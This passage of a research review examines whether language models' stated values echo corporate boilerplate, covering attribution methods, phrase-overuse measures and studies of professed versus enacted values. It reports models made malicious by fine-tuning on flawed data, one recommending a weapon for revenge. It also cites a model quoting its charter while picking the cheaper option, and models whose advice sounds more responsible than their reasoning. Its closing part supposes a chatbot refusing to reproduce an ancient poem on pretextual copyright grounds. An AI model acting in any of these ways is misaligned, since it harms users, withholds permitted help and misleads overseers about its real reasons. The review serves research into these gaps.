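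They tested this on models that had become malicious after fine-tuning on flawed data, such as bad medical advice. One model's answer to a question about revenge recommended buying a weapon and included remarks about identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Standard influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the new method linked it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Retraining without the highest-ranked examples reduced the malicious behaviour more when the ranking came from the new method than when it came from standard influence functions.

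A much faster version measures only how strongly each example activates the trait direction. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for standard influence functions. It did well when the training examples resembled the test questions but sometimes failed when they didn't, such as when errors in maths problems made a model malicious. It may also fail on boilerplate, because a privacy policy looks nothing like a user's question about lying to a friend.

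To apply this method, researchers would need a direction in the model's activations that represents institutional framing. They could perhaps get one from the difference between the activations on compliance-style and personal explanations of the same value, but they would have to check that it didn't just represent formal writing. The experiments used fine-tuning data, and it is unclear how well the method works on pretraining data, where each example has far less effect on the model.

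### Different methods, different documents

The choice of method can largely determine which documents appear responsible. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, text similarity as judged by a separate model, or shared words. Across model families and sizes, methods that used different kinds of information agreed little on how to rank the training data.

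The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between those based on shared words and those based on text similarity.

Schoenegger and Roth found in individual cases that repeated prompt templates often determined what BM25 selected. Institutional boilerplate is also repeated template text, so keyword search could rank it highly even if it had no effect on the model. Influence functions have the opposite bias because they underestimate each copy's effect. If both methods identified boilerplate as a source, that would be much stronger evidence than either result alone.

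### How to trace values to institutional text

Some researchers test how features of the text affect a model instead of tracing its values to particular documents. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports that training on explicit moral judgements shifted a model's reasoning about animal welfare more than training on concrete descriptions of the same scenarios. Codes of conduct consist largely of explicit commitments, so their form may make them more influential than one would expect of such dull text. But such experiments can't identify which documents gave an existing model its values.

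A study that could would need an open model such as OLMo, with public training data and saved versions from each training stage. It might go as follows:

1. Write pairs of answers that take the same position in different framings. One might say that honesty matters because it maintains stakeholders' trust, and the other that it matters because people deserve the truth. Record how much more likely the model finds the institutional version, before and after post-training.
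2. Search the training data for stock passages and group the near-copies of each one. For comparison, assemble groups of essays and news stories about honesty, and of repeated notices with no ethical content.
3. Estimate each group's influence on the difference between the two answers, using a group formula and scoring passages instead of whole pages. Run a keyword search and a trait-based method as checks.
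4. Train small models on four versions of the data: the full collection, one that keeps a single copy of each stock passage, one with no stock passages, and one that is missing an equal amount of other text. Repeat each run several times, and give every model the same post-training.

The last step matters most, because it tests the estimates and separates the effect of repetition from the effect of content. If keeping one copy of each passage reduces the institutional framing almost as much as removing every copy, repetition is responsible. If only complete removal reduces it, the content matters but the extra copies don't. Using fixed pairs of answers also allows the test to include models that aren't capable enough to discuss their values.

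If neither change made a difference, boilerplate could still have influenced the values the model professes. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported a set of facts, accuracy on those facts fell by less than 4 percentage points, from about 20%. The models could apparently get many of the answers from other text or by guessing. Institutional framing also appears in news reports, textbooks and job adverts, so a model could learn it from those even if every code of conduct were removed. Researchers would then need to remove the framing wherever it appears, which is much harder than finding copied sentences.

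## Observing deployed models: how official their value statements sound and whether they act on them

Deployed chatbots sound official in measurable ways. Claude's answers express professionalism and transparency more often than almost any other value, and models' workplace emails are more uniformly formal than people's. But no published survey appears to have compared chatbots' value statements with institutional text, so their official tone could come from boilerplate, post-training or what users ask for. Models' stated values only loosely predict their choices, although people show a similar gap, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask.

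### What would count as an echo

A chatbot asked whether it is acceptable to lie to a coworker may explain that honesty builds trust and that transparency helps organizations function. IBM's magazine article *The AI ethics illusion* gives this example but doesn't measure how typical it is. An answer like this could echo institutional text in its phrases, framing or tone. Phrases are the easiest to count. Framing is harder to detect, because a model can argue that honesty is good for organizations without using any stock phrases. A formal tone is the weakest evidence of the three, since doctors, lawyers and academics also write formally.

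*Antislop* (2025) uses a simple measure for phrases:

overuse = rate of the phrase in model text ÷ rate of the phrase in human text

To detect an institutional echo, we also need to know how common the phrase is in institutional text. Suppose researchers ask a model and a group of people the same questions about honesty, and collect codes of conduct published before ChatGPT's release. These rates are invented to illustrate the comparison:

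| Phrase | People's answers (per million words) | Model's answers | Codes of conduct | Model ÷ people | Codes ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "transparency and accountability" | 2 | 60 | 150 | 30 | 75 |
| "it's worth considering" | 10 | 300 | 5 | 30 | 0.5 |
| "the highest possible standards" | 1 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

Only the first phrase could be an echo of institutional boilerplate. The model overuses the second just as much, but codes of conduct rarely contain it. The third is typical boilerplate that the model doesn't use when it answers questions.

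A real study would need a lot of human writing. If 5,000 people each wrote 100 words, a phrase with a rate of 2 per million words would turn up about once in total. It would be better to choose several hundred stock phrases before looking at the answers and add up their counts.

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) searched 145,090 texts for phrases that each model used more than the other models did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b favoured "audit trail" and "tamper evident", while GLM-4-32B favoured "resonates deeply". This method can't detect phrases that all the models overuse equally, as they might if the phrases came from boilerplate.

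Models can overuse a phrase for reasons other than its repetition on the web. When *Antislop* compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Google's gemma-3-12b with human text, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in the model's writing. Repetition online is unlikely to explain the model's overuse of a name so rare in human writing. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that "testament to" appeared 222 times per million words in English text by models, and suggests that such stock phrases spread when developers train one model on another's output.

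The words models overuse in general text aren't especially associated with ethics either. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared human and model continuations of text, and its English list of overused words includes "align", "crucial", "potential" and "revolutionize". These sound more like business strategy than ethics. But the continuations weren't answers to questions about values, where we would expect boilerplate to have the most effect.

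Finding that a deployed model's value statements echo institutional boilerplate wouldn't explain why they do. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines models' habit of correcting or intensifying their own statements, as in "good, indeed excellent". It attributes the habit mostly to preference optimization but acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compared human text only with text from finished assistants. A study of boilerplate should apply the phrase measure to both a base model and the assistant built from it.

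### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, is the largest survey of values in use. The team took a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each conversation. The team counted both values that Claude's answers stated and values they only implied. For example, advice to renegotiate a job implies that personal agency matters.

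This produced 3,307 different values, but a few dominated:

| Value in Claude's answers | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

The most common value among users was authenticity, at 3.8%. That comparison exaggerates the difference between Claude and its users because, to protect privacy, the team counted only the values users stated outright.

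Transparency also varied less from task to task than any other value. Many others appeared mainly in particular settings, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. So Claude has something like a standing commitment to transparency, a word common on corporate ethics pages. The rest of the list sounds more like a description of a good assistant than a code of conduct, and the ten most common values don't include integrity, compliance or accountability.

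However, the labels are the labelling model's words, not the ones Claude used in the conversations. If Claude explained its reasoning in plain English, the labelling model might have labelled that "transparency". Human reviewers agreed that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but a label can fit an answer without appearing in it. A labelling model that tends to use official vocabulary could make the answers look more official than they were. Huang, Durmus and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its training emphasized it.

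Users' requests probably explain much of the professionalism. The subjective conversations included marketing copy and job applications, which call for a professional manner whatever the model learned in pretraining. Post-training may well explain the rest, since Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the researchers found that many of the values fit those categories. The survey didn't include a base model for comparison, so it can't show whether repeated text contributed.

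### The tone of models' writing

*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a game built for the study. The player is a human resources officer who has to resolve five awkward situations by email. In one, a valuable new engineer asks for a private office, which company rules reserve for managers, and the player has to refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. Gemini 3 Flash scored over 600 emails from people and models for formality and empathy on a scale from 1 to 7.

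Models' emails were mostly both formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more. When models rewrote people's emails, the results were more formal and empathetic than the originals. One Qwen model couldn't make models' emails blunt and casual on request until researchers showed it examples written by people.

The role lends itself to an official tone, but people given the same role wrote in many different ways, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the uniformity of the models' writing. Part of that variety came from frustration, since some players became curt after failing repeatedly.

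The judge's preferences may explain more. GPT-4o judged whether each email succeeded, and it passed 23.5% of the emails written by people, 48% of Qwen 3's and 54% of Kimi K2's. It still mostly preferred models' emails after the researchers adjusted for length. They also tested ten judge models and found that larger ones agreed with each other more and preferred subtler messages. Developers who use models like these to choose between answers in training could reinforce this style even without boilerplate in the training data.

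Boilerplate such as a whistleblowing policy is formal and shows little empathy, but hardly any emails by models or people combined those two qualities. The models sounded more like the therapists and consultants that Lu and colleagues found near the default assistant persona than like a policy.

The same is true outside the workplace. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) gave models well-known moral dilemmas and found them cautious, scholarly and solicitous. They praised the question, apologized for their limitations and invited further discussion. The study links this manner to a "trained service persona". Codes of conduct don't usually praise readers' questions, so these habits more likely come from post-training, though the caution could have come from pretraining or post-training.

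### Reasons that recur across prompts

Framing is harder to see than tone or vocabulary because it shows in the reasons a model gives. In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding recurring reasons. They gave six models the 62 statements of the political compass test, with 420 versions of the prompt for each, and collected 156,240 responses. Some prompts asked the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an 81-year-old or someone on the far right.

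For each statement, the method works as follows:

1. Separate the responses that support the statement from those that oppose it, and split them into sentences.
2. Convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar sentences have similar numbers.
3. Group similar sentences, discarding groups of fewer than ten and any group so large that it covers more than half of the sentences.
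4. Take the sentence nearest the centre of each group as its representative.
5. Use a language model to remove representatives that give no reason, such as "I agree with the proposition".

The team calls the remaining sentences tropes. Similar justifications appeared across models and prompts, even when the models' overall positions differed. The positions were easy to change. The model Mixtral could reach the far left or the far right of the test when the prompt assigned it that identity.

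Most studies of models' values measure the positions models take. If a model's reasons are more stable than its positions, these studies could miss a framing that it uses on both sides of an argument. For example, a model could appeal to stakeholders' trust whether it supports or opposes a workplace rule.

The tropes aren't evidence of where the reasons came from. They may be the standard arguments on each issue, which any well-read person would know. The method also discards 95% of sentences, including any unusual reasons. But it would adapt well to studying boilerplate. Researchers could add sentences from codes of conduct, sermons and advice columns before grouping, then see which kind of text most often shares a group with the models' reasons. That would measure shared framing even when the wording differs.

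### What models say about contested issues

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers with World Values Survey results from 90 countries. He chose 55 questions on which countries differ widely, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable, and asked the model each one five times. He also turned each question into a request for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do after their 19-year-old son comes out as gay.

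Claude's survey answers were closest to the averages for Germany, with a correlation of 0.86, and the Netherlands, with 0.85. The United States came 14th, at 0.77. On most questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than every country's average. One person with consistently liberal views could also fall outside the range of these averages, because each combines the answers of people who disagree. The result is therefore less surprising than if Claude's answers were unlike any individual's.

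Next, Pourdavood added to the requests for advice a sentence saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Egypt and Japan. Claude adjusted how it presented its advice, but the positions behind the advice barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 itself judged those positions, and a person who rated 40 of the answers agreed closely with its judgments.

A model can change its wording to suit the reader without changing its position. As the tropes suggest, it may also be able to keep its institutional wording while its position changes. Evidence about either the wording or the position therefore doesn't tell us much about the other.

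Claude's positions depend little on prompt wording. Without the survey instructions, it refused more questions but gave the same answers to the rest. Pourdavood argues that when a constitution comes from the same culture that dominates the training data, it may reinforce existing leanings. This is plausible and would fit the earlier finding that post-training can exaggerate majority views. But if pretraining and post-training push in the same direction, researchers can't tell from the finished model how much each contributed.

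The environment is a good subject for this question because companies publish a lot about it. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, Hamish van der Ven describes a study in which he and his students asked four chatbots about the causes, consequences and solutions of nine environmental problems. The chatbots favoured gradual measures such as cleaner technology and public education. They rarely used the term "environmental justice", avoided questioning endless economic growth, and blamed governments far more often than businesses.

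This is what we would expect from a model that had learned from corporate sustainability pages, since companies have good reason to recommend technology and avoid blaming corporations. But governments and international bodies also recommend gradual measures, and developers may train models to avoid radical proposals on any subject. The article includes no human answers to the same questions, so we can't tell whether ordinary people would have suggested anything more radical.

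In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) compared 31 models with humans, using questions from a German survey of 2,552 people. Nineteen models scored above the German average both for emotional concern about the environment and for how they thought about environmental problems, while four scored below it on both. The models also recommended changes in heating, travel and diet that would cut a household's emissions substantially.

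Yet most of the models put the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide between 50 and 200 euros, well below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of 300 euros. Eleven gave figures of no more than about 100 euros, roughly in line with the prices companies paid for permits in the European Union's carbon market.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can express strong concern and recommend that people change their habits without ever suggesting changes to the economy. Many corporate sustainability pages combine concern and gradualism in the same way, but so do government information campaigns and much journalism. The models also shifted towards the views of whoever they were told was asking, such as a chief financial officer or a committed environmentalist. A company employee and an activist may therefore get different framings from the same model, and a survey that uses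 only neutral prompts would miss this.

### An early model with little post-training

Most deployed models have had extensive post-training, so tests of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2021 are a useful contrast. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), Johnson, Panai and colleagues asked it to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues revisited the results in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026).

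GPT-3 often changed the values expressed in texts it summarized. An Australian firearms law treats owning a gun as a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3's summary warned that the law would lead to confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense", and urged readers to contact their representatives. GPT-3 also turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice. It preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and its cultural agency UNESCO much better.

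The researchers suggest that language written to win consensus resists this kind of change. Repetition could be another reason. Web pages quote UN declarations very often, so the model may have learned their framing well. Or the declarations may conflict less with American views than the other texts did. Official status alone can't be the explanation, because the firearms law was official too.

The firearms summary also gives some support to the rival explanation, that developers rather than web text make models sound official. It reads like a campaign leaflet, so this early model did not fall back on an institutional voice even when summarizing a law. Today's assistants may therefore have acquired that voice later. But the researchers ran most texts only six times, chose striking examples to report, and studied summaries rather than statements of the model's own values.

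### A conjecture about value words

A more sceptical view is that models learn how organizations use value words without learning to apply the values. This is a conjecture based on informal observation of chatbots, not on experiments. If true, it would change how institutional language matters.

The argument starts with rules that developers adopt for mixed reasons. A chatbot might decline to reproduce a poem out of "respect for creators" when the developer is more worried about a lawsuit. It might also say "I have to be honest" before telling a user that it doesn't know whether it has feelings, even though nobody had questioned its honesty. A model learns words from how people use them, so if training text and approved answers keep using "care" or "honesty" to describe decisions made for other reasons, the model's sense of those words should drift. It might eventually learn to present any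 decision in the language of values.

Boilerplate would be an obvious source of such usage, especially where companies engage in ethics-washing. On this view, repeated boilerplate would do harm more by teaching models that a commitment to transparency needn't affect what they do than by making them favour transparency.

The conjecture predicts that models will be poor at connecting value words with actions, or at least poor at acting on those words when they use them. The evidence is against the first prediction and mixed on the second.

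### The gap between professed and enacted values

For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options, and each option expressed a different value from a standard list of ten, which includes security, achievement and benevolence. When the researchers named a value and asked four models to choose the matching action, the models were right 88.7% of the time. So the models understand the ordinary meaning of these words well enough to recognize the values in practice.

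The team then compared the values that ten models professed on a psychological questionnaire with the values they chose in the scenarios. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took the same tests. Both models and people act on their professed values only loosely, so a loose match doesn't show that a model fails to understand a word like "benevolence". The correlations rest on only ten values, so the difference is not strong evidence that models follow their professed values less closely than people do.

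The ten models, five from American developers and five from Chinese ones, made almost identical choices. Every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or higher, whereas some pairs of people chose in nearly opposite ways. Similar pretraining data, similar post-training, or developers training on one another's outputs could produce this uniformity. The researchers attribute it to alignment training, but they didn't test base models.

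Choosing from a list is still some way from giving advice. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, used 4,941 dilemmas and asked models which of the same ten values their advice should encourage or discourage. The models then wrote the advice, either straight away or after reasoning in steps. Another model identified the values in what they wrote. The table gives the agreement between stated values and advice for 500 of the dilemmas, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

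| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

When the models reasoned before answering, the agreement got slightly worse in three of the four. GPT-4o's reasoning often included values such as achievement and power that its advice then left out, while security and concern for others were more likely to carry over. The researchers suspect that post-training favours socially acceptable values in the final answer, which would make a model sound more responsible in its advice than in its reasoning.

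These scores probably overstate the inconsistency, because the measure treats a value as neutral when the advice doesn't mention it. If a model says that security matters and then writes a short reply about something more urgent, the measure scores it as less consistent, even though nothing in the reply goes against security.

The way researchers ask about values can affect the results as much as the choice of model. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, first by asking which of two values mattered more and then by having the model choose between actions in dilemmas. When models had to choose an option in both tests, the two rankings often agreed only weakly. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions,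 because its remaining answers reflected stronger preferences. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation often fell to zero or below.

A single figure for the gap is therefore not very informative. Forced choices make models state preferences they may hardly have, and anyone who believed the conjecture about value words would see this as insincerity. Telling models their own stated ranking before the dilemmas didn't reliably help, and it made the Claude models less consistent. So listing values in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model acts on them.

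Some researchers study models' choices instead of their stated values. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models from ten developers choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. All 20 had similar preferences, and their favourite kinds of question included explaining concepts and troubleshooting. These preferences resemble the helpfulness and clarity in Claude's conversations, so models' words and actions may agree fairly well on these everyday values. But choosing between tasks doesn't test whether a model would keep a promise of transparency when doing so had a downside.

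The best support for the conjecture comes from training experiments. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and measured how each model's choices changed on 66 values. A score of 0.5 meant that training had closed half the gap between the model's earlier choices and perfect adherence to a value. The researchers also tried to predict these changes in advance.

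Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether changing one would change the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the two values was a much better predictor, at 0.45, where the most any such method could reach was about 0.89. So if training makes a model more honest, we can't tell from the descriptions which other values will change. This doesn't show that the models misunderstood the words, because a separate program compared the descriptions. But it does suggest that how a model applies a value can differ from the value's written meaning, as in Baines and colleagues' experiment, where a model sometimes quoted its charter word for word and still picked the cheaper crew.

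Refusals would be the best place to look for the same thing in deployed models. Huang, Durmus and colleagues found that Claude stated ethical values outright mostly when it resisted or redirected a user. A value is most likely to be at stake then, but a developer's legal and commercial worries are also strongest, so the pattern fits both a sincere use of value words and the conjecture. Asking a model for a poem by someone who died a thousand years ago could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model refused to reproduce the original text, citing respect for the creator's rights, it would be using the phrase where the reason for it no longer applies.
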